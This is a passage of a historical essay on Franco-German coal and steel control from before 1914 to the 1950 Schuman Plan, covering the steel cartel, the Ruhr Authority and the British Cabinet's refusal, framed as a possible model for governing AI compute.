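# The High Authority of the European Coal and Steel Community: supranational control of war resources, and whether it could be a model for AI compute

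## Coal, steel and war between France and Germany before 1945

The High Authority was the nine-member executive of the European Coal and Steel Community, through which France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg ran a common market in coal and steel. The six states signed the Community's founding treaty in Paris in 1951. The High Authority took office in 1952 and merged into a larger executive in 1967, and the treaty expired in 2002. It could give orders directly to mines and steelworks, tax their output and, in a crisis, cap each one's production. Robert Schuman, the French foreign minister who proposed the scheme in 1950, had a political purpose: he wanted to make war between France and Germany "materially impossible". The Community's record also bears on whether rival states could pool or ration compute, the processing capacity of the specialised chips that train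 and run AI systems.

### From coal to steel to weapons

In the first half of the twentieth century, steelmaking began with turning coal into coke, because raw coal softens and clogs a blast furnace. Only some grades of coal were suitable. Coke-makers baked them in airless ovens at around 1,000 °C to drive off the tar and gas, leaving hard, porous lumps of nearly pure carbon. Furnace crews loaded the coke into a blast furnace with iron ore and blew hot air in from below. The burning coke gave off heat and carbon monoxide, which removes the oxygen from the ore. The coke was also hard enough to hold up the tonnes of material above it while the gas passed through.

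Pig iron ran out at the bottom of the blast furnace. It contained about four per cent carbon, which made it brittle, so steelmakers burned most of the carbon off. Some used the Thomas process, which blew air through the molten metal in a converter and suited the phosphorus-rich ores of Lorraine. Others used the Siemens-Martin process, with an open-hearth furnace that also took scrap.

Gun barrels, shells, armour plate, warship hulls and the railways that carried armies all required large amounts of steel, so a country's steel output roughly limited the forces it could equip. The same firms often supplied civilian and military customers. *Les relations entre les sidérurgies française et allemande* (Berger, 2007), a history of the two steel industries, describes how Krupp of Essen and the French firm Schneider competed for railway and artillery orders in the Balkans before 1914.

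German steel output fell steeply after August 1914 and did not regain its pre-war level during the First World War, even under the full mobilisation of the Hindenburg Programme. In *Import Dependence and Strategic War Planning*, Donges (2024) attributes this to shortages of coking coal and transport rather than ore, which Germany still mined in Lorraine and bought from Sweden.

### Ore in Lorraine, coke in the Ruhr

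Coal from the Ruhr, the coal and steel district of western Germany, made excellent metallurgical coke, unlike French coal. Lorraine had large deposits of minette, an iron ore. After Germany annexed part of Lorraine from France in 1871, German firms invested heavily there, sending some of the ore to the Ruhr and bringing coke back to the local furnaces. French works across the new border also burned German coke, more than a million tonnes of it in 1894.

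Ownership also crossed the frontier. The de Wendel family had steelworks on both sides. In 1898 one de Wendel presided over the Comité des Forges, the French steelmakers' association, while the family firm belonged to its German counterpart. A year later the family bought a coalfield in Westphalia to secure its fuel supply.

Despite such ties, industrialists still wanted to own the other side's minerals. In September 1914 two Ruhr magnates, Thyssen and Kirdorf, urged the German chancellor in a memorandum to annex mining districts in north-eastern France and Belgium. Hugo Stinnes went further in 1915 and asked for Normandy, because of the ore near Caen. Berger notes that parts of German heavy industry did not support these demands.

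After the First World War, the Treaty of Versailles returned Lorraine to France, gave it the Saar's coal mines and placed the Saar inside the French customs system for fifteen years. By Berger's figures, Germany lost 80 per cent of its 1913 iron ore supply, more than 40 per cent of its pig iron capacity and more than 30 per cent of its steel capacity. But minette had met only about 19 per cent of the Ruhr works' needs in 1913, Donges finds, and they replaced it mainly with richer Swedish ore. Germany's remaining ore, chiefly around Salzgitter, was poor and took a lot of coke to smelt.

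France gained many furnaces in the settlement but was still short of coke, as its steelmakers had feared during the war. *A Case of Continuity* (Gillingham, 1979), a study of the region's coal and steel cartels, describes interwar France as the world's largest coal importer, at 17 to 25 million tonnes a year. Between 2.7 and 4.3 million tonnes of that was coking coal, and Ruhr mines normally supplied four-fifths of what the Lorraine works needed.

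Luxembourg was even more exposed. Steel was its only significant industry, and it exported about 90 per cent of the steel it made. Gillingham judges that this left the country at the mercy of the Ruhr. ARBED, its dominant steel firm, owned mines near Aachen, but these were also in Germany.

French and German industry had once depended on each other, but over time Germany came to need France less. By 1938 Germany was importing nearly 9 million tonnes of iron ore a year from Sweden and only 5 million from France. Gillingham concludes that French producers had little left to bargain with except the political and military power of the French state.

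The gap in steel output was wide before the First World War, narrowed after it, and opened again before the Second. Berger (1995), in *Les effets de la grande crise sur les relations franco-allemandes*, which follows the two industries through the Depression, puts German production at four times the French from the start of the century. Defeat cut the German figure by half. By 1929 Germany had climbed back to its 1913 level, which implies something like 16 million tonnes on the eve of the first war and perhaps a quarter of that for France. The same article gives these figures for the years that followed:

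| Crude steel, million tonnes | 1929 | 1932 | 1933 | 1934 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany (customs area) | 16.2 | 5.8 | 7.6 | 11.9 |
| Saar | 2.2 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| France | 9.8 | 5.6 | 6.5 | 6.1 |

The slump had brought French and German steel output level for one year. German output then rose sharply under the Nazi government, while French output slipped back. In 1938 Germany, which by then included the Saar, made 22.7 million tonnes according to Donges, about two and a half times what Germany and the Saar together had made in 1933.

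### The occupation of 1923

The Treaty of Versailles required Germany to deliver coal to France, Belgium, Luxembourg and Italy for ten years as part of its reparations. The recipients could demand coke instead, at three tonnes of coke for every four of coal. After Germany fell behind on its reparations, French and Belgian troops marched into the Ruhr on 11 January 1923, in France's first attempt to control the region. The steel magnates backed a campaign of passive resistance.

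Berger stresses that economic aims soon outweighed military ones. The occupiers worked through the Inter-Allied Mission for the Control of Factories and Mines (MICUM, from its French initials), which included France, Belgium and Italy but not Britain. By the end of 1923 the resistance had broken. Stinnes, Krupp and then the other industrialists accepted the French terms, and in November MICUM signed contracts directly with the firms. The coal and coke that followed allowed a sharp rise in French output early in 1924.

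The occupation worked in the narrow sense that France got its fuel. But it required keeping an army there, and the Dawes Plan, the reparations settlement of 1924, led to that army's withdrawal in August 1925. The occupation also did serious political damage. Ernest Bevin, the British foreign secretary, argued in 1946 that it had set back Europe's recovery, brought on the great inflation and weakened the Weimar Republic, Germany's first democracy, in ways that helped the Nazis.

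### The steel cartel of 1926 to 1939

After the soldiers left, the steelmakers tried to settle matters among themselves through a cartel, an agreement among competing firms to fix prices, share out markets or limit output. Rail manufacturers had offered an early model. Inventing Europe's *Creating cartels* describes how German, French, Belgian and British companies agreed in 1884 to leave each national market to its own producers and to set prices and quotas (each participant's share or ceiling) for the rails they exported. The Ruhr mines sold their coal through a similar syndicate.

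On 30 September 1926 the steel producers of Germany, France, Belgium and Luxembourg founded the International Steel Agreement, often called the International Steel Cartel. Austria, Hungary and Czechoslovakia joined the following February. Each quarter the cartel's committee estimated how much crude steel the members should make in total, and each national group received a fixed percentage. The first shares, on a base of about 25.3 million tonnes a year, were 40.45 per cent for Germany, 31.89 for France, 12.57 for Belgium, 8.55 for Luxembourg and 6.54 for the Saar.

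Payments were meant to keep the groups to their quotas. According to Berger, each group paid a dollar into a common fund for every tonne it produced. A group that exceeded its quarterly quota paid four dollars on each extra tonne, and one that fell short received two dollars per missing tonne, up to a tenth of its quota. Germany's initial quota was about 2.56 million tonnes a quarter. Producing 10 per cent more would have cost its steelmakers roughly a million dollars, while producing 10 per cent less would have earned them about half a million. A Swiss trust company monitored the production statistics.

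German producers began to exceed their quotas almost at once, and they soon objected to the terms. In early February 1927 the London press reported that they would leave in April unless their percentage rose, according to a cable in Papers Past's *Big Steel Trust* (1927). Within days a second cable, Papers Past's *The Iron Pact* (1927), reported that the Germans had withdrawn their resignations and the members had revised the quotas. The largest producer could get the rules changed by threatening to leave, because nothing obliged it to stay.

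Historians disagree about what drove the overshooting. Gillingham attributes it to booming demand inside Germany. Barbezat, in *International Cooperation and Domestic Cartel Control*, a summary of a dissertation on the cartel, attributes it to rising export orders. He finds that the Germans did pay the most in penalties, though less than newspapers of the time claimed. On either account, the fines failed to hold production down. In *Cooperation and Rivalry in the International Steel Cartel, 1926–1933*, Barbezat (1989) finds that the cartel could not fix its members' shares of production but did limit trade between them. With its home market protected, each national industry could then organise a domestic cartel.

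The Depression ended this first version. Members cut output by agreed percentages through 1930, quarrelled over the reference years for new quotas, and gave up in 1931 after Belgian firms dumped steel on export markets. Producers from the same four countries started again in 1933 with a looser scheme, which set quotas only for exports and used joint sales agencies to sell the main products abroad. British producers associated themselves with it in 1935 and American ones in 1938. It did well as a business arrangement, and Berger credits it with close control of the market and a recovery in steel prices.

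The steel cartel could do nothing about rearmament, and its members had never meant it to. Once its quotas covered only exports, steel that a German mill sold to a German tank factory did not count against any limit. Rearmament even made the cartel run more smoothly. German mills were so busy at home that they could not fill their market quotas, and Gillingham shows that they gave the unused quotas to grateful partners. After Germany seized the Sudetenland in 1938, the German group took over the steel market there, cut the Czech producers' sales in it and divided most of the lost sales among the western members. The Czechs protested, but the French and British delegates kept silent. On 16 March 1939, the day after German troops marched on Prague, British and German industrial federations signed an agreement that called for a wide network of further cartels.

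In 1926 François de Wendel, president of the Comité des Forges, said such industrial pacts mattered economically but not politically, since similar ones had existed before 1914 and had not prevented war.

Germany's conquests brought together coal and steel industries that the cartel had left divided. Hitler invaded Norway in 1940 partly to protect the route for Swedish ore, and the defeat of France that summer brought Lorraine back under German control. According to Donges, minette, the region's iron ore, made up 7 per cent of the Ruhr's imported ore in 1938 and 31 per cent in 1943. That year the territories under German control produced 34.6 million tonnes of steel.

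### What "supranational" means

Each of these arrangements gave some control over coal or steel, but none was supranational. In an ordinary treaty body, government delegates agree on a rule, often with a veto for every state, and each government then applies it to its own citizens and companies under its own law. If a steelworks exceeds an agreed limit, only its own government can make it stop. The coal clauses of Versailles followed this pattern, giving France a claim on the German state but not on German mine owners. When the state did not deliver, France sent troops, and MICUM dealt with the mine owners directly only under the occupation. The cartel also bound producers directly, but only as long as they found membership worthwhile.

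States that create a supranational body consent once, by treaty, to a defined set of powers. Within those powers, the body can bind firms and states without each government's consent to each decision. Under a supranational quota system, officials who answer to no single government could cap the output of a steelworks in Essen or Lorraine and fine the company if it exceeded the cap. France's first demand after 1945 was instead for international ownership of Germany's mines and steel industry. CVCE's *The International Authority for the Ruhr* records that the French Foreign Ministry put this to the other occupying powers, and that they refused.

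## The International Authority for the Ruhr, 1948–1952

France had also wanted to separate the Ruhr from the rest of Germany and place it under an international regime. The region lay in the British occupation zone, and Britain refused that too. From February 1947 the French pressed a smaller demand, for an international organisation to manage the Ruhr's industries and distribute their output. According to CVCE, France wanted to keep the Ruhr's resources out of arms production and stop the big German trusts from forming again.

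The British and Americans needed Ruhr coal for the Marshall Plan, the American programme for rebuilding Western Europe's economies, and in November 1947 they gave management of the mines to a German administration despite French objections. But they also wanted to set up a West German state, which required French agreement. Britain accepted an international body for the Ruhr largely to win that agreement. In March 1948 the United States also accepted, provided the body helped the Marshall Plan.

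### The London conference of 1948

Delegates from the United States, Britain, France, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg worked out the terms in London and approved a first set of principles on 5 March 1948. The US Department of State's *Report of the Working Party on the Ruhr* reproduces them. An international agency would divide Ruhr coal, coke and steel between German consumption and export, and would make its decisions by majority vote. The occupying powers had to create it before a provisional German government existed, though the American ambassador, Lewis Douglas, told Washington that one day before would be enough. The principles also allowed for a later arrangement to coordinate the Ruhr's coal and steel with those of other areas.

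Douglas noted for the conference record that the scheme would stop German authorities and managers from using artificial practices to distort trade in coal and steel, while other countries accepted no such limits. He called the restrictions necessary, but warned that the United States would find it very hard to impose them on German business unless other countries treated Germany the same way. Otherwise, he said, German firms would be at a competitive disadvantage that did not improve security, and the United States, which was financing German imports, would bear part of the cost.

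That autumn General Lucius Clay, the American military governor, drafted a charter for the new body. In *The United States Military Governor for Germany (Clay) to the Department*, he argued that it should only split output between home use and export. It should have no say over which German users received the domestic share, except in industries that the Allies had banned or limited on security grounds. The steel cartel of the 1930s had not limited what German mills sold at home, and Clay's agency would not generally control the use of steel within Germany either. The occupation forces and, from January 1949, a separate Military Security Board were responsible for preventing rearmament.

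Clay expected the negotiations to be "difficult and devious". The six governments agreed on the text in December 1948 and signed it in London on 28 April 1949.

### The agreement of 28 April 1949

The US Department of State's *Agreement for an International Authority for the Ruhr* (1949) gives the agreement's full text. The Authority consisted of a Council of government representatives and a secretariat whose staff could not take instructions from any government. Its offices were in Düsseldorf, and Georges Kaeckenbeeck, a Belgian, headed the secretariat.

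The Authority's main function was to divide the Ruhr's output between export and German use. Under Article 14 the Council fixed the minimum amounts of coal, coke and finished or semi-finished steel that the Ruhr had to make available for export, and it could specify grades. It had to ensure other countries "adequate access" while taking account of Germany's essential needs. Its figures also had to fit the programmes of the Organisation for European Economic Cooperation (OEEC), the body of Marshall Plan countries, and the occupying powers' ceiling on German steel output. In 1949 that ceiling was 11.1 million tonnes a year, about half of what Germany, then larger in territory, had made in 1938.

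Article 15 let the Council examine German freight charges, prices, quotas, tariffs and commercial arrangements that affected Ruhr coal and steel. If it found that one of them was artificial or discriminatory and harmed other countries' access or trade, it could order the Germans to change or end it. Article 16 protected foreign-owned interests in Ruhr companies. When the occupation ended, the Authority might also take over controls on the concentration of ownership, on former Nazi supporters in management, and on production and investment programmes, unless the governments gave those controls to another body.

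To check compliance, the Authority could demand regular reports and forecasts, call witnesses, question firms and officials, and examine records and plants in the Ruhr.

The United States, Britain, France and Germany had three votes each on the Council, and Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg had one each, making fifteen. An ordinary decision needed eight votes, so the three occupying powers, with nine, could pass one on their own. A few matters, such as setting an export figure for pig iron, required twelve. The six signatories held exactly twelve votes without Germany, so German votes could never block something all the others wanted. Until a German government accepted the obligations in the agreement, the occupation authorities cast Germany's votes, and a British officer sat in the German seat.

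The Council could not carry out its own decisions, so it sent them to the occupation authorities, who had to make sure the Germans complied. The authorities could alter an export allocation only if it clashed with other Allied agreements on financial aid or on sharing out coal and steel. Once the occupation ended, the German government would take over this duty. If it failed, the signatories' representatives, voting without Germany, could serve notice, hear its reasons, declare it in default by majority vote and recommend measures against it. In urgent cases they could tell it to suspend an action at once, and it then had fifteen days to ask for a hearing.

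The Authority was not supranational. It could not fine mines, tax them or give them orders, and its members covered its costs in proportion to their votes. A government could be outvoted on the Council, but every decision still had to go through an occupying army to reach the Ruhr, and would later have had to go through the German state.

### The charge of discrimination

Ophüls (1951), in *Von der Ruhrbehörde zum Schumanplan*, set out the German objections article by article. He was an official in the West German justice ministry and wrote in the government's bulletin while parliaments were deciding whether to ratify the treaty that would replace the Authority. He had good reason to make the Authority look bad, but the text of the agreement supports most of his points.

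Ophüls accepted that countries should share output in a shortage, because a country that expects open markets for its coal in normal times cannot fairly keep all of it when coal runs short. He objected that the agreement made the Ruhr share its output without guaranteeing it open markets. The Council could divide Ruhr output at any time, even without a shortage, but had no claim on any other country's output. Foreign buyers had no duty to admit German coal and steel in normal times, or to cut their own production alongside the Ruhr's in a slump. The Ruhr therefore became a buffer that had to supply its customers in a shortage and could lose them when coal was plentiful.

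He found the same gap in Article 15, which banned discrimination by German sellers but not against them. The article also required the Council to consider the requirements of international peace and security, and Ophüls thought this vague enough to justify holding German industry down. He also objected to Germany's standing in the Authority, which dealt only with German production but gave Germany just a fifth of the votes. Because Germany was a member but not a signatory, it took no part in decisions on enforcement, on the transfer of disarmament powers or on amendments. German was not an official language of the Authority, although it sat in Germany.

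Article 26 of the agreement barred the Authority from using its powers to protect any country's commercial interests, and any two members could lodge a formal complaint about its policies. But neither provision imposed any obligation on French or Belgian mines.

German politicians mostly wanted to widen the scheme. In a radio address on 1 January 1949, Karl Arnold, premier of North Rhine-Westphalia, the state that contains the Ruhr, proposed a common arrangement covering Germany, France and the Benelux countries. Konrad Adenauer, who became West Germany's first chancellor that September, called for the Authority to take in the French, Belgian and Luxembourg basins. According to CVCE, he made this a condition for recognising it. He soon dropped that condition.

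### The Petersberg Agreement and the Bundestag

Adenauer wanted the Allies to stop dismantling German factories for reparations. CVCE's *Session of the German Government (Bonn, 25 October 1949)* (1949) records him already arguing for Germany to take its seat on the Ruhr Council. Three weeks later he told the Bundestag, the West German parliament, what the Allies expected in return. The record of that sitting, the Deutscher Bundestag's *17. Sitzung* (1949), shows he said he had been told that the Western Allies saw dismantling chiefly as a question of security, and that Germany could make a substantial contribution by working with the Allied security board, recognising the Ruhr statute and sending a voting member in place of its observer.

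Adenauer signed the agreement on 22 November 1949 at the Hotel Petersberg with the three High Commissioners, who supervised the West German government for the United States, Britain and France. German History in Documents and Images' *The Petersberg Agreement (November 22, 1949)* (1949) reproduces the text. West Germany declared that it would apply to join the Authority and promised to stay demilitarised. The Allies took eighteen named plants off the reparations list. These were seven steelworks and eleven plants that made synthetic fuel, rubber and related products. The Allies also stopped all dismantling in Berlin and relaxed the limits on shipbuilding, but they kept the limit on steel production.

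Adenauer presented the agreement to the Bundestag two days later, and the debate ran through the night. The Deutscher Bundestag's *18. Sitzung* (1949) records his main argument that joining created no new burden. He said the Authority's powers already bound Germany, which could escape them only by force it did not have, and that sending a delegate simply meant Germans would cast the three German votes. A communist deputy, Renner, mocked the power of three votes against fifteen.

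Erich Ollenhauer replied for the Social Democrats, the main opposition party, that joining meant accepting the statute without amendment. He said that Article 15 would give foreigners decisive influence over prices and wages throughout Germany, and that the other members could regulate Ruhr output to suit their own markets. Adenauer had quoted trade union leaders who thought it useful to join, but Ollenhauer pointed out that these leaders expected the Authority to cover all of Europe's heavy industry.

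Adenauer answered that the only question was whether to send a delegate or let the dismantling run to its end, and he accused the Social Democrats of preferring the dismantling. Their leader, Kurt Schumacher, shouted that this was not true and called him "the Federal Chancellor of the Allies". By then it was after three in the morning. The Bundestag's president suspended the sitting for nearly three hours while party representatives tried to persuade Schumacher to withdraw the remark. When he refused, the president excluded him for twenty sitting days. The deputies still in the chamber then voted down the opposition's motions, including a communist one to censure Adenauer for bypassing parliament.

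Adenauer insisted that West Germany had not become a party to the Ruhr agreement, but an Allied spokesman in Bonn said that Adenauer had definitely committed the country to the statute's obligations (Papers Past, *Control of the Ruhr*, press report of 23 November). The Dutch treaty series also treated the commitment as an accession, dated 16 December 1949 (Tractatenblad, *Overeenkomst tussen Nederland, België, de Verenigde Staten van Amerika, Frankrijk, Luxemburg*, 1951). The distinction mattered because the Allies could hold a treaty party to its obligations after the occupation ended, though according to Ophüls no Allied government ever tried to do so.

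### Coal allocations and the end of the Authority

The Authority began work in September 1949 and used only a few of its powers. Every quarter it fixed how much coal West Germany had to export. It never set export quantities for steel, because foreign buyers had no trouble getting steel. It rarely used its right to examine German trade practices, and Ophüls confirms that it never used its powers over foreign-owned interests.

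Coal caused little friction at first, because an export minimum places little burden on a producing country with coal to spare. Shortages had almost disappeared by early 1950, and unsold stocks built up in the second quarter. The Council, including the Germans, agreed its first four quarterly allocations unanimously.

The Korean War began in June 1950, and Europe was soon short of coal again. German industry now had to do without every tonne that the Council reserved for export. In the first three quarters of 1951, the other members outvoted the German delegates on how much coal to export. Ophüls credited German membership with preventing some of the harm that the statute made possible, but conceded that a general coal shortage had pushed the Authority into using Article 14 more widely. The 1951 votes suggest that German delegates had little influence once the other members badly needed the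 coal.

By this time the other governments had little use for the Authority either. CVCE reports that the British preferred to take important questions to the OEEC, where decisions required unanimity, and that the French thought the Americans and British dominated the Ruhr Council. France had offered Germany equal control over coal and steel in May 1950, and Schuman promised Adenauer that the Authority would end by the time the new common market opened. The British Foreign Office (1951) advised ministers on 28 May 1951 to accept the Authority's abolition and also drop the ceiling on German steel. Britain seems to have wanted something in exchange. A 1951 Associated Press dispatch, listed in the Fondation Jean Monnet's *Autorité internationale de la Ruhr* (an inventory of papers in the archive of the French planner Jean Monnet), reported that Britain would agree to abolition only if West Germany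 delivered the scrap metal it had promised.

In the autumn of 1951, several parliaments were about to debate the Schuman treaty, and the Allies worried that more open quarrels in the Council would turn them against it. They moved the coal question to Bonn, where the economic advisers of the Allied High Commission could negotiate more calmly. The resulting formula tied German coal exports to the level of production, and the Allies allowed the Germans to charge more for exported coal. This left the Authority with no work on coal.

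The six governments agreed on 19 October 1951 to wind up the Ruhr Authority as the new Community took over. CVCE dates the formal end of the Ruhr Authority's regulatory work to 27 May 1952. Its Council met for the last time on 11 February 1953, the month the common market in coal opened.

### What the Community kept and what it reversed

The Treaty of Paris, which founded the Community, gave the High Authority several of the Ruhr Authority's powers. It could share out scarce coal and steel, forbid discriminatory practices, demand information from companies and examine their investment plans. Its members, like the Ruhr secretariat, were to take no instructions from governments.

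The new treaty applied these rules to every member, and Ophüls showed how it gave Germany the reciprocal terms missing from the Ruhr arrangement. Article 59 allowed supplies to be allocated only in genuine shortages, covered the output of all six countries and let a court review how the Community used it. Article 4 obliged each state to admit the others' coal and steel without duties or quotas. In a slump, Article 58 spread production cuts across the whole Community, so no country could protect its own mines at the Ruhr's expense. Germany also had the same standing as France in the political institutions.

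The Ruhr Authority depended on the occupation for enforcement, so its control over Germany would have weakened as the Allies handed back power. The High Authority could bind companies directly and fund itself through a levy. In return, France had to place its own mines and steelworks under the same rules as the Ruhr's.

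## The Schuman Declaration and Britain's refusal, 1950

On 9 May 1950 Robert Schuman read out a declaration at the French foreign ministry, offering to put French coal and steel under a common authority with Germany's. Jean Monnet, the head of the French planning board, had drafted it with a few colleagues over the previous weeks. Three days after the declaration, Dean Acheson, the US secretary of state, sent Washington his Paris embassy's account of the drafting in *Telegram from Dean Acheson to James E. Webb on the Schuman Plan* (1950). Schuman and the prime minister, Georges Bidault, had approved the project in late April. Monnet then talked to a few ministers one at a time, but consulted hardly any officials and nobody from the steel industry. The cabinet gave final approval on the morning of 9 May after a very short discussion. The French said any other method would have meant endless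 delay.

### What Schuman proposed

In the *Declaration of 9 May 1950*, Schuman proposed placing all French and German coal and steel production under a common High Authority, in an organisation that other European countries could join. The governments would appoint independent members, with equal representation, and agree on a chairman. The Authority's decisions would be enforceable in France, Germany and the other member countries, subject to some form of appeal. Schuman did not specify whether the Authority would give its orders to governments or directly to firms.

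Pooling did not mean common ownership, and Schuman left open who should own the mines and steelworks. He wanted coal and steel to cross borders free of customs duties and discriminatory freight rates. The High Authority would ensure that French and German buyers got them on identical terms, so a Lorraine steelworks could expect to buy Ruhr coke on the same terms as a German one. It would also modernise production, develop joint exports and raise workers' living conditions. Mines and mills in different countries started from very unequal positions, so Schuman proposed three temporary measures: a production and investment plan, payments to even out prices, and a fund to help firms restructure.

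Critics compared the scheme to a cartel, and Monnet's group replied in a memorandum. It argued that industry delegates ran cartels through secret agreements, whereas independent officials would run the High Authority in public view. It also argued that the High Authority would share out production and equalise prices only during the transition, and that the eventual result would be much the same as under perfect competition.

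Schuman claimed that this "solidarity in production" would make war between France and Germany not merely unthinkable but "materially impossible". He did not explain how, but the implied safeguard was that neither government could divert its coal and steel to a secret arms build-up, because it would share control of both with the other. He proposed that a United Nations representative report publicly twice a year on whether the organisation was keeping to its aims, but the declaration did not ban making steel for weapons or provide any way to check what customers did with the steel. When an American asked how the plan fitted in with Western defence, a senior member of Monnet's group replied that the merged industries could produce any extra armaments more efficiently.

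Schuman also proposed that governments sign a treaty containing the essential principles and submit it to their parliaments for ratification. An arbitrator would then help them settle the details and decide any question on which they were deadlocked. Monnet's group told the Americans that nobody could appeal against the arbitrator's decisions after ratification. Schuman also called the plan a first step towards a European federation. Both points would cause difficulties with the British government.

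### What France, West Germany and the United States stood to gain

Monnet's group had set out the French case in a memorandum of 3 May, which was the basic paper for the cabinet's discussions. According to Acheson's telegram, the group argued that French steelmakers could not compete with German ones, partly because of the price of coal, and that limiting German output would not solve the problem. The group expected that the Germans would soon ask the Allies to raise the ceiling on their steel output to 14 million tonnes a year, and that France would object but give way when the Americans insisted. The Germans would then dump steel abroad, France would retreat behind tariffs, and the pre-war cartels would return.

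France was also losing its hold on the Ruhr. According to *Record of conversations between Mr. Bevin, Mr. Acheson and Mr. Schuman* (1950), Schuman told the British and American foreign ministers on 11 May that his government had "felt obliged to precipitate matters". He mentioned the impasse over international control of the Ruhr and the deadlock over Law 75, an Allied law on reorganising the region's coal and steel companies. In the declaration, Schuman promised that the High Authority would respect the Ruhr Authority's powers only as long as they lasted. A permanent treaty between equals would preserve France's access to Ruhr coke after the occupation ended.

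Étienne Hirsch, Monnet's deputy, thought the plan might also force France to close as much as a fifth of its coal capacity. French officials expected Lorraine's heavy steel industry to do better than the Ruhr's once both competed on equal terms. They preferred to say little about either prospect in public. In *The United States and the Schuman Plan*, a study of French diplomacy in these years, Lovett (1996) describes France as determined to limit the competitive advantages of German heavy industry, and treats the Community as the product of ordinary political bargaining.

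West Germany would gain the equal standing with France that it lacked in the Ruhr Authority. The Allied restrictions would remain for the time being, but they would be harder to defend once Germany's neighbours had accepted similar rules for themselves. Schuman reportedly sent Adenauer an outline of the plan over the weekend before the announcement. Adenauer wanted to declare his support immediately.

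The United States had been pressing for West Germany's integration into Western Europe, but doubted that France could lead the effort. Monnet's group expected the United States to welcome a French initiative. The plan might also make it easier to rearm Germany, a step France opposed. One member of the group told the embassy that, in his personal view, France would have no reason to object to German rearmament once it no longer feared German aggression.

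### The French condition, 9 May to 1 June

Ernest Bevin, the British foreign secretary, received the text on the afternoon of 9 May. Six days later, a junior Foreign Office minister told the Commons that Bevin had had no earlier information about it (Hansard, 1950). When Schuman and Acheson came to London for talks on 11 May, Bevin complained to them. He had thought that Britain, France and the United States, which administered Germany together, had agreed to consult one another. Many people assumed that Acheson had been in on the plan because he had been in Paris the day before the announcement, but he denied it. He told Bevin that governments sometimes had to surprise their friends, as Britain had when it devalued the pound.

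Schuman apologised for the embarrassment and blamed the danger of leaks. He said France had wanted to produce a "psychological shock", but had only made a proposal and had "not negotiated with anybody". He seems not to have mentioned his message to Adenauer. In the Commons on the same day, the prime minister, Clement Attlee, welcomed the idea of Franco-German talks.

Monnet and Schuman spent the following days explaining the plan to British ministers and officials. They wanted every government that joined the talks to accept the main principles from the start, above all a High Authority whose decisions would be binding. The conference could then work out how to apply them.

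On 25 May Bevin, in *Message from Ernest Bevin to Robert Schuman (25 May 1950)*, argued against a full international conference because no country could attend one without a good deal of preparation and some commitment. He wanted France and Germany to start direct talks, with Britain taking part from the outset in the hope of joining the scheme once its workings were clearer. The same day, the French sent a draft communiqué for all the participants to sign, which appears in CVCE's *Memorandum from the French Government to the British Government (25 May 1950)* (2013). Its signatories would declare themselves "resolved" to pool their coal and steel and to set up an authority whose decisions would bind them. The French added that Adenauer had already accepted the text.

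The British replied on 27 May that they would keep to Bevin's method. According to The Press' newspaper report *Steel and Coal Merger* (1950), a French spokesman said that nobody had to sign up to an agreement in advance, but the participants did have to accept the principle of an authority that could overrule their governments on coal and steel. By then the Commons had risen for the Whitsun holiday and would not sit again until 13 June.

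On 30 May the French tried to reassure the British in a note, reproduced in CVCE's *Memorandum by the French government to the British government* (2013). They promised that no state would be committed until its government had signed a treaty and its parliament had ratified it. The treaty would define the High Authority's powers and the means of appeal against its decisions. To answer British worries about full employment, the French argued that no country could protect its jobs for long while unemployment grew among its neighbours, and that the High Authority would encourage general expansion. But they would not compromise on the Authority's independence from governments, and called this "partial fusion of sovereignty" their contribution to solving Europe's problems.

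The next day the British offered to attend if the communiqué ended with a paragraph on their special position. They would take part constructively, in the hope of finding a scheme they could join, but would make no more precise commitment. The French refused this and sent a revised text on 1 June. In it, the signatories were no longer "resolved" to create the High Authority but made its creation their "immediate aim". The French would go ahead without Britain if it had not accepted by 8 p.m. on 2 June.

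American officials thought both sides were going too fast. According to the Otago Daily Times' *Schuman Plan* (1950), they thought Schuman should explore his idea with whomever he liked, and that nobody should ask Bevin to accept it in principle until the French had worked it out in more detail.

### The Cabinet meeting of 2 June

British officials met on the morning of the deadline and recommended refusal. Sir Edward Bridges of the Treasury signed their report, reproduced in CVCE's *Report by Committee of Officials (2 June 1950)* (2012). They found the economic arguments for and against joining inconclusive, so they saw no cause for alarm if the others went ahead. "The main issues are really political", they wrote. Britain's settled policy was not to commit itself irrevocably to Europe unless it could measure the effects, and the French were asking for that kind of commitment. The officials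 did not rule out some pooling or some loss of sovereignty, but thought it wrong to promise either without knowing more precisely what it involved.

Herbert Morrison, the deputy prime minister, and Kenneth Younger, a Foreign Office minister, visited Bevin that morning in the London Clinic, a private hospital. CVCE's *Record of a conversation with Ernest Bevin on the Schuman Plan* (2012) reproduces the official note of their talk. They told him that the revised French wording would not legally commit Britain, but that the word "aim" still contained the scheme's basic idea, which they described as a European organisation through which German industry could be controlled. Bevin said that a commission should first have advised governments on whether such a scheme was desirable. He called the French terms an ultimatum and feared that accepting them would invite the French to use the same tactic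 again. But he also wanted the plan to succeed, and suggested that ministers from the countries concerned meet to settle the procedure.

The Cabinet met at 2.30 p.m. with Morrison in the chair. The prime minister, foreign secretary and chancellor of the exchequer were absent. According to CVCE's *Conclusions of a meeting of the Cabinet on the refusal to participate* (2012), the ministers present agreed that no British government could accept the principle before seeing any details. They could not tell how the scheme would affect the country's key industries, exports and employment.

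Ministers also said that Britain's Commonwealth ties set it apart from the other European countries, and that it should be slow to accept the principle without consulting the other Commonwealth governments, especially as the principle appeared to involve "some surrender of sovereignty".

Nationalisation appears in neither the Cabinet minutes nor the officials' report. The Labour government had nationalised the coal mines in 1947 and passed a law to nationalise steel, so it plausibly had this in mind when it worried about key industries, although the declaration did not propose any change in ownership.

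Some ministers suspected that the French had a hidden political motive, perhaps to avoid new commitments to Western defence. Someone suggested arguing that the Germans needed permission from all the occupying powers to negotiate, but Attlee had already welcomed the talks in public.

Ministers also considered accepting the French text with reservations, as some other governments had done. Officials had told them that the Dutch had made theirs explicit. The Cabinet rejected this option because it thought that joining with mental reservations and withdrawing later would harm relations with France more than staying out.

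The Cabinet refused the French text and proposed a ministers' meeting, which was Bevin's idea. The French did not take it up. On 3 June Pierre Uri, one of Monnet's advisers, drafted an unfavourable response for the French foreign ministry, and the six governments that had accepted the text announced that they would open negotiations.

Britain published its own statement the same day, reproduced in CVCE's *British communiqué on the Schuman Plan (3 June 1950)* (2012). The government would neither accept nor reject the French principles in advance. It argued that it would be worse to accept them and then have to withdraw after learning how they would work.

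### Parliament and the British alternative

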